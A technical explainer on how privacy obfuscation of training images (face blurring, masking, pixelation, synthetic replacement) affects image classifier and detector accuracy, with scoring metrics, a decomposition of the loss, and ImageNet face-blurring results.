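# Training vision classifiers on partially obfuscated images: how much accuracy is lost, and how the loss is measured and bounded

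## Obfuscated training images and how accuracy is scored

Image obfuscation is the deliberate alteration of a picture to hide some of its content. Publishers of image datasets use it to protect the people in their photographs by blurring faces, covering number plates, pixelating heads, or painting a synthetic person over the real one. Obfuscation is partial when it affects only some regions of an image, or only some of the images in a dataset. A computer-vision model trained on partially obfuscated images may perform worse than one trained on clean (unobfuscated) images. The gap can be too small to notice or large enough to make the model useless, depending mainly on what the publisher hid and what the model has to recognise.

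An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest score. An object detector also locates objects, so it outputs a set of rectangles, called boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Nearly all current classifiers and detectors are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm feeds the network labelled images and gradually adjusts those numbers so that the outputs better match the labels. Researchers then fix the numbers and test the network on labelled images that weren't used in training. The long-standing benchmark for classification is the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images. The equivalent for detection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), whose 2017 edition has about 118,000 training images.

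### Why publishers hide faces and number plates

The usual reason for obfuscating training images is privacy law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the processing of personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2020) keeps this wording, which covers a recognisable face in a street photograph. Under Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, reprinted in *GDPR Recitals*, the rules do not apply to anonymous information, including personal data altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. The alternative is to ask every passer-by for consent, but Hukkelås and Lindseth note in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) that this is often infeasible. Blurring only the face may not satisfy the recital,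 since clothing and build can still identify a person.

The legal definition of personal data looks stable for now. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states announced a common position on simplifying the Union's data rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, press release). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

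Driving datasets show the effect of these rules most plainly. *A2D2* (Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues, 2020), which Audi recorded in southern Germany, blurs number plates and pedestrians' heads in more than 400,000 images, citing the GDPR. *PAVE* (2025), a Chinese driving dataset, blurs faces and plates under China's Personal Information Protection Law. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a collection of images from fixed traffic cameras in India, blurs faces, plates, and the camera names and timestamps printed on the frames.

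Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in photographs of other things, such as chairs, dogs and beer. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) counted 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the dataset. More than 90% of the images in some categories, such as volleyball and military uniform, contained a face. They released the face annotations and argued for hiding faces as a standard step in building datasets.

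### From a detector to a mask

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, describe the typical release procedure as two steps. A detector first finds the private regions and marks them in a mask, a map with a one for every pixel to hide and a zero for every pixel to keep. An operator then changes the marked pixels. If X is the image, M the mask and T the operator, the released image X′ is

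X′ = (1 − M) ⊙ X + M ⊙ T(X)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where M is zero the original pixel passes through untouched; where M is one, the pixel comes from T(X). Everything that distinguishes blurring from pixelation or blacking out sits in T.

Publishers build the mask in different ways. The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) set its face and plate detectors to catch almost everything, which produced many false alarms, and then discarded any detection that did not overlap an already labelled pedestrian or vehicle. Geyer and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector and paid crowdworkers to correct its boxes, because no detector finds every face and this one also mistook many animals for humans. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) published its face and plate boxes with the 163,200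 images so that later users can try other treatments of the same regions.

*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes a pipeline that needs no specially trained detector. It gives text prompts such as "person" and "license plate" to SAM 3, a general segmentation model, and runs SAM 3 again on enlarged crops of each vehicle to catch small plates. A second model estimates which way each head points. If a person faces more than 130 degrees away from the camera, the pipeline does not anonymize the head, because only the back of it shows.

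The mask rarely fits the face exactly. *DRIVE-C* (2026) blurred ellipses over faces and tight rectangles over plates, while the Urban Vision team enlarged each face box by 20% before masking it. Hukkelås and Lindseth also hid entire bodies. They followed each person's labelled outline and widened it slightly.

Whether images are labelled before or after obfuscation also matters. For *BMD-45* (2026), a traffic-camera dataset, volunteers drew the vehicle boxes on unblurred images, and the team applied the blur afterwards. The labels can therefore be correct about details that are no longer visible in the released images. Buettner and colleagues aim to anonymise recordings before anyone labels them, which protects people earlier but gives annotators less detail to work from.

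### The operators

Masking-out replaces the region with one constant colour c, so T(X) = c. This preserves only the region's position and shape. Mahloujifar and colleagues use black and call the operation cropping. Yang and colleagues use the average colour of the training images, a grey, and call the operation overlaying. Hukkelås and Lindseth use the value 127, the middle of the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

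Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. It is written T(X) = X ∗ G, where ∗ is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights G across the image X. The weight of a neighbour at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²), so nearby pixels count most and a larger σ gives a smoother result. Blur spreads out the original information more than it deletes it, which attackers can sometimes exploit.

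Blur strength varies between studies. Hukkelås and Lindseth fix σ at 7 pixels for every face, which hides a small, distant face but only softens one that fills the frame. Yang and colleagues instead scale the blur to face size, setting its radius to a tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the image. They also extend each box on every side by a tenth of its own diagonal. A box 60 pixels wide and 80 high has a diagonal of 100 pixels, so they extend it by 10 pixels on every side and, if it is the largest box, use a blur radius of 10. They also blur the mask, so that its values fall gradually from one to zero at the border and the picture has no sharp edge around the face.

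Pixelation lays a grid over the region and gives every pixel in a cell the cell's average value. With square cells of b by b pixels, the new value of a cell is

(1 / b²) × (sum of the b² original pixel values in the cell).

Fan's *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* specifies pixelation by the width of each block in pixels, b. Mahloujifar and colleagues specify the number of blocks along each side of the image, and the two conventions are easy to confuse. On a 64 by 64 pixel face, "4 × 4 pixelation" in Mahloujifar and colleagues leaves 16 large blocks, while Fan's b = 4 leaves 256 small ones. The 1 × 1 setting in Mahloujifar and colleagues fills the entire face with its average colour, which is much like masking-out except for the choice of colour.

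A patch of 4 by 4 grey pixels, all inside the mask, shows the difference between the two simplest operators. (At this size, two blocks by two blocks and cells of two pixels by two pixels come to the same thing.)

```
original             2 by 2 pixelation    masking-out (127)

 40  60 200 220       60  60 200 200      127 127 127 127
 60  80 180 200       60  60 200 200      127 127 127 127
100 100  30  10      110 110  30  30      127 127 127 127
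120 120  50  30      110 110  30  30      127 127 127 127
```

The top-left cell, for instance, becomes (40 + 60 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 60. Pixelation reduces the patch's sixteen numbers to four, from which a model can still learn that the patch is brightest at the top right. Masking-out makes every possible patch look identical.

DP-Pix adds random noise to the pixelated cells in order to obtain a mathematical privacy guarantee. The guarantee is differential privacy, which Fan adapts to pictures as follows. Two images are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in at most m pixels. The procedure satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε if, for any two neighbours, no output is more than e^ε times as probable from one as from the other; a small ε therefore means strong protection. Changing m pixels by at most 255 each can move the cell averages by at most 255m/b² in total. Adding noise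 from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, is enough if its scale is that amount divided by ε:

noise scale = 255m / (b²ε).

Fan then clips the results to between 0 and 255. In the patch above, noise draws of 12, −30, 5 and −41 would change the cells from 60, 200, 110 and 30 to 72, 170, 115 and 0, with the last value clipped from −11.

The formula also shows why pixelation has to come before the noise. With Fan's default settings (m = 16, b = 16, ε = 0.5), the noise scale is about 32 grey levels. With cells of only 2 by 2 pixels, it would be 2,040, and almost every cell would be pure black or pure white. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the name DP-Pix for a variant with Gaussian noise, applied only to the masked region, so a result for "DP-Pix" is hard to interpret without knowing which noise and grid were used.

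Realistic replacement fills the region with a synthetic face or body made by a generative model. DeepPrivacy2, the system that Hukkelås and Lindseth use, blanks out the region, generates a new person to suit the surroundings and pastes the result back into the photograph. For full bodies, it also uses the joint positions so that the synthetic person keeps the original pose. The generator does not receive the pixels it replaces, so Hukkelås and Lindseth rate the protection as similar to masking-out. Buettner and colleagues start from the blurred head instead of a blank region to keep the coarse lighting and colour.

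### Scoring a classifier and a detector

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring. If a photograph of a man drinking beer in a barber's chair is labeled "beer bottle", and the classifier ranks "barber chair" first and "beer bottle" second, the image counts as correct under top-5 but not top-1. Yang and colleagues prefer top-5 for ImageNet, where many pictures contain several objects and some categories, such as Eskimo dog and Siberian husky, are nearly indistinguishable.

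Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the total area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label, its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, and no other detection has already been matched to the same object.

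Average precision (AP) turns these decisions into a single score. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. The scorer ranks the detections by confidence, works down the list, and averages the precision over all levels of recall, counting zero for levels the detector never reaches. For example, suppose there are three pedestrians and the detector makes three detections, of which only the second most confident is a false alarm. The detector finds the first pedestrian at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, and it never finds the third. AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56.

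The COCO version repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results over thresholds and object classes. The misplaced box in the example above would pass at four of the ten. AP50 uses only the most lenient threshold, 0.50. Scores called AP are not always comparable. nuScenes uses distance thresholds instead of overlap thresholds. Buettner and colleagues use a model's own predictions on the original images as the reference, so their AP measures how much the model's output changes after anonymisation, and a high value does not show that the original predictions were correct.

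### Comparing models, and kinds of shift

Accuracy loss is a reference model's score minus the score of the model under study. Interpreting it requires knowing which images each model was trained and tested on. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on obfuscated images in their main experiment, and in further runs obfuscated only the test images or only the training images. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained on altered images and tested on the originals, as did *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which presents a driving dataset. This matches a common situation in industry, where a company trains a model on privacy-protected data and then uses it with an ordinary camera. Two training runs with different random starting points give slightly different scores, so Yang and colleagues, like Hukkelås and Lindseth, averaged three runs. This is prudent when the loss may be a few tenths of a percentage point.

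When training and test images are treated differently, the model faces a distribution shift, which is any difference between the population of images used to train or test it and the population it classifies in use. Covariate shift changes how common different images x are, p(x), but not the probability of each label y for a given image, p(y | x), as when a detector trained mostly on daytime streets is used at night. Conditional shift changes p(y | x) itself, as when the same white van would be labeled "ambulance" in one city and "delivery" in another.

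## Three sources of accuracy loss

A model that works with obfuscated images can lose accuracy for three reasons. Information loss occurs when the obfuscation removes evidence about the label that the rest of the image doesn't supply. For example, a grey box over a musician's face may also cover the harmonica. Mismatch loss occurs when training and test images are treated differently, such as when a network trained on clean photographs is tested on images with faces covered by grey boxes, or the reverse. The third source is the gap in accuracy between a real network and the best possible classifier, which exists even on clean images and which obfuscation can widen or narrow.

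*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) divides a trained classifier's shortfall in accuracy into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best one the chosen type of model can represent. Estimation error is the further gap from training on a limited sample of images. A larger network usually reduces approximation error, and more training images reduce estimation error.

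### The four train/test combinations

| Trained on | Tested on | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | How well does the model do without any privacy protection? |
| clean | obfuscated | What happens to an existing model when its image supplier starts hiding faces? |
| obfuscated | obfuscated | What does protection cost if developers and users only ever handle obfuscated images? |
| obfuscated | clean | Can a company train on a protected dataset and then use the model with ordinary cameras? |

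The notation acc(C→O) means the accuracy of a model trained on clean images (C) and tested on obfuscated ones (O), and the other combinations follow the same pattern. On obfuscated test images, mismatch loss is acc(O→O) − acc(C→O), because the two models are tested on the same images and differ only in their training.

The subtraction works only if everything else stays fixed. Yang and colleagues have ImageNet results for all four combinations, but the clean-trained models they tested on obfuscated images were pretrained models from PyTorch, while they trained the others themselves. On clean images, PyTorch's MobileNet had a top-5 accuracy of 90.3%, and their own version had 86.7%. That gap is much larger than the effect of blurring faces. Comparing the drops within each set of models is safer than comparing raw scores across the sets, but it is still rough.

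For the full split, let best(C) and best(O) be the accuracies of the best possible classifiers of clean and obfuscated images. The learner's shortfall is gap(C) = best(C) − acc(C→C) on clean images and gap(O) = best(O) − acc(O→O) on obfuscated ones. Then

```
acc(C→C) − acc(C→O) =   best(C) − best(O)        information loss
                      + gap(O) − gap(C)          change in the learner's shortfall
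                      + acc(O→O) − acc(C→O)      mismatch loss
```

When both the training and test images are obfuscated, the last line no longer applies. When only the training images are obfuscated, the test images are complete, so there is no information loss in this sense. The entire difference acc(C→C) − acc(O→C) is then mismatch loss, even though evidence missing from the training images causes it.

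### Why obfuscation cannot help the best possible classifier

The best possible classifier takes the true probability of each label for a given image and picks the most probable one. The error that remains is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[1 − max_c p(y = c | x)]

Here c runs over the labels and E is the average over images x. The Bayes error is above zero whenever some images are ambiguous. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out that using the Bayes classifier requires the true class distributions, which are rarely available in practice.

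The best classifier of clean images is at least as accurate as any classifier of obfuscated images. Suppose a classifier g reaches 90% accuracy on obfuscated images. Obfuscating each clean image and passing the result to g gives a classifier of clean images that also reaches 90%. This holds even if the obfuscation adds random noise, as DP-Pix does, because the new classifier can generate the noise itself.

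The formula gives the same result. Suppose two equally common photographs become identical once a grey box covers the face. Before obfuscation, one is a dog with probability 0.9 and the other a cat with probability 0.8, so the best classifier is right 85% of the time. Afterwards it must give both the same answer. The probability of "dog" is now (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, so the best answer is "dog", which is right 55% of the time.

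Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020) state in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* that transforming the input can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it. A one-to-one transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged because each output comes from a single original. Mapping several images to the same output also leaves it unchanged if those images have the same most probable label. For example, blacking out the face of a passer-by in front of a volcano may not raise the Bayes error for recognizing volcanoes.

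The argument assumes that the obfuscation depends only on the image and on chance. If annotators look at the label while choosing what to hide, the outline of the mask can add information that the original image lacked. "When the obfuscation itself predicts the label" discusses this problem.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses information loss as a defence. The owner of a dataset alters it to raise the Bayes error, which lowers the maximum accuracy anyone can reach by training on it without permission. But this limit strictly applies only to test images altered in the same way, as the two-cue example below shows.

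### Why a trained model can still gain

A real network learns from a limited training set rather than the true probabilities, so it can sometimes be more accurate with less input. Rimanic and colleagues analyse nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by a vote among the most similar training images. With unlimited data, they advise against transforming the input. With limited data, a transformation that shrinks the input and rearranges it usefully often reduces estimation error by more than the lost information increases error. However, many of the transformations they consider are pre-trained networks that extract useful features, and a black box over a face is unlikely to help as much.

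Random hiding can also act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove that, in linear regression, setting inputs to zero at random and scaling up the data to compensate has the same effect as penalising large coefficients. If an input is missing in a share m of cases, the penalty on its coefficient is proportional to m / (1 − m), which is about 0.2 when m is 17%, 1 when m is 50% and 9 when m is 90%. The model therefore relies less on inputs that are often missing. Dropout, a common technique for training neural networks, switches off random units for much the same reason.

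*Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Raynal, Achanta and Humbert, 2020) builds its methods on mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Mixup can raise accuracy despite the visible artefacts, because the network sees new blends on every pass through the data. In the decomposition, such a gain means that the learner's shortfall shrinks by more than the information loss.

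### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier must tell skiers from cyclists, with equal numbers of each. Cue A is in the face region, where goggles suggest a skier and bare eyes suggest a cyclist. It agrees with the label 95% of the time. Cue B is the background, where snow suggests a skier, and it agrees with the label 80% of the time. Errors in the two cues are independent given the label. A publisher blacks out the face in 17% of the images, chosen without regard to the label.

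On clean images, the best classifier always follows cue A, even when cue B disagrees, and reaches 95% accuracy. The odds that A is right are 19 to 1 and the odds that B is right are 4 to 1, so when the cues disagree, A is more likely to be right, by 19 to 4.

On the obfuscated images, a retrained classifier can see the black boxes and learn to use the background whenever a box covers the face:

0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.80 = 0.9245

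No classifier of these images could do better than 92.45%, so the information loss is 2.55 percentage points. A clean-trained classifier that relies on A alone finds no goggles in a black box and calls each of these people a cyclist, which is right half the time:

0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.8735

Its total loss is 7.65 points. Subtracting the information loss leaves 5.1 points of mismatch loss. The learner's shortfall is zero in every case, because each classifier is the best possible one for the kind of image it trained on.

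| Trained on | Tested on | 17% of faces hidden | All faces hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 95% | 95% |
| clean | obfuscated | 87.35% | 50% |
| obfuscated | obfuscated | 92.45% | 80% |
| obfuscated | clean | 95% | 80% |

The bottom row shows why partial obfuscation can cause little accuracy loss. When the publisher hides 17% of the faces, the classifier still learns to recognize goggles from the other 83%, and its accuracy on clean images exceeds the 92.45% ceiling for obfuscated ones. If every face is hidden, the classifier never learns to recognize goggles and has to rely on the background, even when the goggles are visible in the test image.

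Mismatch loss also depends on the model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that retraining takes a lot of computation and raises the question of whether it is always necessary. It would be unnecessary for a clean-trained network that used the background to classify images containing a black box, because that network would already reach 92.45%.

The result changes if nobody can tell which faces the publisher has altered. Suppose the publisher uses realistic replacement and the generator paints goggles on a random half of its synthetic faces. The goggles cue then agrees with the label 87.35% of the time, still more often than the background does, so 87.35% becomes the best possible accuracy. All 7.65 points are now information loss, which retraining cannot recover.

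Zhou and colleagues studied this distinction because of hospital records, where a patient with no recorded vaccination may be unvaccinated or may have had the injection elsewhere. They prove that if the record shows which entries are missing, the best prediction rule stays the same when the rate of missing entries changes, which makes this a case of covariate shift. The result holds when entries go missing at random or for reasons that are always visible in the record. If the record doesn't show which entries are missing, the best rule can change. With black boxes, "use the goggles if the face is visible, otherwise the background" is the best rule whatever share of faces is hidden. But if the publisher uses undetectable replacements, the background becomes the better cue once more than a third of the faces have been replaced.

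Mismatch can also make a model useless when almost no information is lost. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, two inputs carry the same number, and either is enough for a good prediction. The left input is nearly always missing in training, and the right one is nearly always missing in use. A linear model learns to rely on the right input and, in use, does no better than always guessing the average.

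### Information that is present but hard to learn

An obfuscated image can retain all its information and still be useless to a network. In information theory, the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much X reveals about Y, and the data processing inequality says that no computation t can increase it: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object that this measure ignores the effort of extracting the information. Encrypted text has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet no ordinary reader or language model could name the topic. They propose to measure usable information instead:

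I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of available models. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty any model in V achieves given X, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same penalty without X, and usable information is H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a realistic V, encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decrypting it raises the amount. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses this measure to estimate how difficult a dataset is for a given family of models.

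*Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) defines the learnability of an image transformation as the score of a model trained from scratch on the transformed images, for a stated task and training procedure. The same transformation can therefore have a different learnability with a different network or more data.

Scrambling with a fixed secret key, which specifies where each pixel moves, is one-to-one and so loses no information. A standard image network can still fail on the scrambled images, because it relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels and the scrambling separates them. ("Strength of obfuscation, choice of task and protection gained" covers the experiments.) Raynal and colleagues instead shuffle the pixels within each small block with a fresh random permutation every time. This does destroy information, because there is no common key to discover. The 16 pixels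 of a 4 by 4 block have about 21 trillion possible orders, and the original order can't be determined from the shuffled block.

Ranke and colleagues class Gaussian blur as irreversible, which is true for ordinary image files but not for exact arithmetic. Blur multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern with a wavelength of w pixels by exp(−2π²σ² / w²), which is never zero, so anyone with the exact pixel values could reverse it. With σ = 7, stripes 40 pixels apart keep about 55% of their contrast. Stripes 10 pixels apart keep about 0.006%, which reduces a swing of 100 grey levels to 0.006. An ordinary file stores whole grey levels, so rounding erases the finer stripes. Even at full precision, where no information is lost, the faint remains may be as hard for a network to use as a scrambled image.

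Masking-out destroys the covered pixels at any precision, so a classifier can use only what the rest of the picture shows. The shape of the masked area affects how much remains visible. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blacked out 90% of each image in the CUB-200 collection of bird photographs and retrained a network on the masked images. The network reached 62% accuracy when the black pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so scattered holes leave most of the bird recognisable, while a large rectangle can cover it entirely.

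### When experiments cannot separate the parts

Mismatch loss is the easiest part to measure. It is the accuracy a network regains when it is retrained on images obfuscated in the same way as the test images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker et al. (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on clean images scored 76.68% on clean images and 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks retrained on altered images averaged 63.53%, so mismatch explains about 63 of the 76 points lost.

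The remaining 13 points combine information loss with the change in the learner's shortfall, and these experiments cannot separate the two. The retrained score shows that the best possible accuracy is at least about 63.5% on the altered images, and it is at most 100% on clean images, so the information loss could be anything from zero to about 36 points. It could exceed 13 points if the learner's shortfall shrank.

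Song and colleagues use retrained accuracy as a proxy for the information left in an image. This is reasonable for comparing similar treatments with one network, but it can understate the information in scrambled images. If a network does no better than chance on them, they score the same as black rectangles, even though they still contain all the original information. Retrained accuracy can also overstate how much of the picture survives, because a retrained model may learn to predict the label from the mask, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes.

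Collecting more data does not solve the problem in general. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a result showing that, for any learning method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is some population of data on which the method approaches the Bayes error even more slowly. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, report that when the task is to predict a number, no estimate of the smallest achievable error converges rapidly for every population. A network whose accuracy has stopped improving may have reached the highest achievable accuracy or may be far below it, and researchers can tell which only by making assumptions about the data.

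Human judgement gives another estimate of the ceiling. For tasks with two classes, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates the Bayes error as the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all images, where η is the share of annotators who put an image in class 1. For three images with shares of 90%, 60% and 2%, the estimate is (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.02) / 3, or about 17%.

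Ushio and colleagues used annotators' votes to estimate the Bayes error on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05% error of a real network, which a true Bayes error could not be, except through luck in the choice of test images. They prove that having too few votes, here about 50 per image, biases the estimate downwards, in this case by at most 0.28 points, so the number of votes does not explain the excess. They attribute it to the labelling, because the annotators voted on images already reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the dataset's own labels effectively date from before the reduction. Votes on blurred photographs would have the same weakness, because they would show how much people can still make out, and a network might make out more.

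## Image classification when only faces are hidden

Classifiers rarely need a human face to recognise an ImageNet object, so hiding faces should reduce their accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues made the first large measurement of this loss, on a dataset in which 17% of the images contain a face. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, and later studies have mostly found similar losses, although a few categories lose far more.

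### The loss on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks from scratch on three versions of ImageNet: the original images, images with blurred faces, and images with a grey box over each face. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate design, to much deeper ones such as ResNet-152. They tested each network on images treated the same way as its training images. They trained each network three times on each version, from different random starting points, for a total of 135 runs that each took one to seven days.

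On average, blurring faces lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. Covering faces with grey boxes lowered them by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Grey boxes probably lowered accuracy more because they remove everything inside the box, while blurring leaves some of it.

| Network | Top-1, clean images | Loss with blur | Loss with grey boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
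| MobileNet | 65.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 15 | 70.0% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Swin-B (not in the average) | 83.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Swin-B is a transformer, a newer type of network, and its results appear only on the conference poster by Yang and colleagues. It is 27 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but loses at least as much accuracy when faces are hidden, so better networks do not seem to eliminate the loss.

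The figures for single networks are imprecise. For example, AlexNet lost 0.2 points from blurring, which is less than the 0.3-point standard error of its clean score. The stronger evidence is that all 15 networks lost both top-1 and top-5 accuracy with both operators.

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy drops by no more than 1.0%. This holds for top-5 accuracy, but two of the VGG networks lost 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy when faces were covered with grey boxes. Their project page gives a smaller maximum drop, 0.68, for blurring alone, which also holds only for top-5 accuracy.

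The average accuracy loss is small partly because only the 17% of images with faces were blurred. If the entire 0.7-point top-1 loss came from those images, accuracy on them would drop by about 4 points (0.7 / 0.17). This is only a rough estimate, since retraining on blurred images also changes predictions for images without faces.

### Training and testing on different versions

Yang and colleagues also tested clean-trained networks on blurred images and blur-trained networks on clean ones. In the table below, the reference score is the top-5 accuracy of the same group of networks when both training and test images are clean. (Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.)

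| Trained on | Tested on | Networks | Reference | Top-5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | blurred | 24 from PyTorch | 90.7% | 89.9% | 0.7 |
| blurred | blurred | 15 | 89.1% | 88.6% | 0.4 |
| blurred | clean | 15 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 0.7 |

On blurred test images, networks lose 0.7 points of accuracy without retraining and 0.4 points with it. About 0.3 points are therefore mismatch loss, though the two groups of networks are only roughly comparable. For the 15 architectures that appear in both groups, the loss without retraining is about 0.8 points.

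With coloured boxes over the faces in the test images, the clean-trained networks also lost accuracy: 1.1 points of top-5 accuracy with the average grey, 1.3 with green, 1.4 with red and 1.5 with blue. The boxes cover the same pixels and remove the same information, so the differences must come from how the networks respond to an unfamiliar patch. A likely reason is that standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour from every image, which turns the grey box into zeros but leaves a bright blue one as a strong, uninformative signal.

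The blur-trained networks averaged 69.1% top-1 accuracy on clean images, slightly below their 69.4% on blurred ones. In the example of skiers and cyclists, hiding 17% of the faces did not lower accuracy on clean images because the rest stayed visible. ImageNet is closer to the case in which every face is hidden. In ImageNet, 17% is the share of images that contain a face, and the publishers blurred nearly all of those faces, so a network trained on these images has almost no clear faces to learn from.

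### Which categories lose most

Yang and colleagues then averaged the results for each category over all networks and runs. Categories lost an average of 0.30 points of top-5 accuracy where blur covered less than 1% of the image area, and 4.04 points where it covered 8% or more. The correlation between blurred area and accuracy loss was 0.44 for top-5 and 0.28 for top-1, so blurred area accounts for about 19% of the variation in top-5 loss between categories and 8% of the variation in top-1 loss.

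The position of a blurred face matters as well as its size, since blurring the face of a spectator behind a volleyball player removes little evidence of volleyball. Yang and colleagues calculated how much of each object's bounding box the face boxes covered. This overlap correlated with the accuracy loss slightly more strongly than blurred area did, at 0.46 for top-5 and 0.32 for top-1.

| Category | Share of object box covered by faces | Top-5 loss with blur |
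|---|---|---|
| harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
| snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

Snorkels have the largest overlap of the three but the smallest loss, possibly because the tube sticks out above the face and the water around it is also a clue.

For masks and harmonicas, the team used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. In their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the object itself when ResNet-152 classified the clean image. After blurring, it highlighted a different area, and the prediction was wrong.

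These losses barely affect the overall score because each ImageNet category has 50 test images and so counts for one thousandth of the total. A loss of 9 points in one category lowers the average by 0.009 points. A classifier used only for clothing or musical instruments can be expected to lose more accuracy than the ImageNet average, because faces appear in 59% of clothing images and 48% of instrument images, but in less than 2% of bird and insect images.

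### Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies

Some of the largest changes in top-1 accuracy occurred in categories with hardly any faces. With training and testing on blurred images, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs, from 50.8% to 38.0%, and rose by 16.9 points for Siberian huskies, from 46.3% to 63.2%. Information lost to blurring cannot explain these changes, because most photographs in both categories contain no human face.

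Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies look so similar that the networks choose between them almost arbitrarily. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on clean images tended to choose "Eskimo dog", while those trained on blurred images tended to choose "Siberian husky". Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true breed is among the network's five highest-ranked labels, changed by 0.4 points for Eskimo dogs and 0.2 for huskies. The standard errors of the four top-1 scores are all below 2 points, so the switch is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Why blurring favours huskies remains unexplained.

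Three other pairs behaved in the same way:

| Accuracy fell | Change in top-1 | Accuracy rose | Change in top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | −12.8 | Siberian husky | +16.9 |
| projectile | −13.9 | missile | +14.2 |
| tub | −7.6 | bathtub | +7.1 |
| American chameleon | −8.3 | green lizard | +3.6 |

Part of the problem is that ImageNet's categories overlap. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an analysis of the mistakes that accurate networks still make on ImageNet, treats every Siberian husky as an Eskimo dog too, and "missile" and "projectile" as one category. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that a bathtub is also a tub. They estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images, which most researchers use for testing, show objects from several categories. This also makes top-1 accuracy less reliable.

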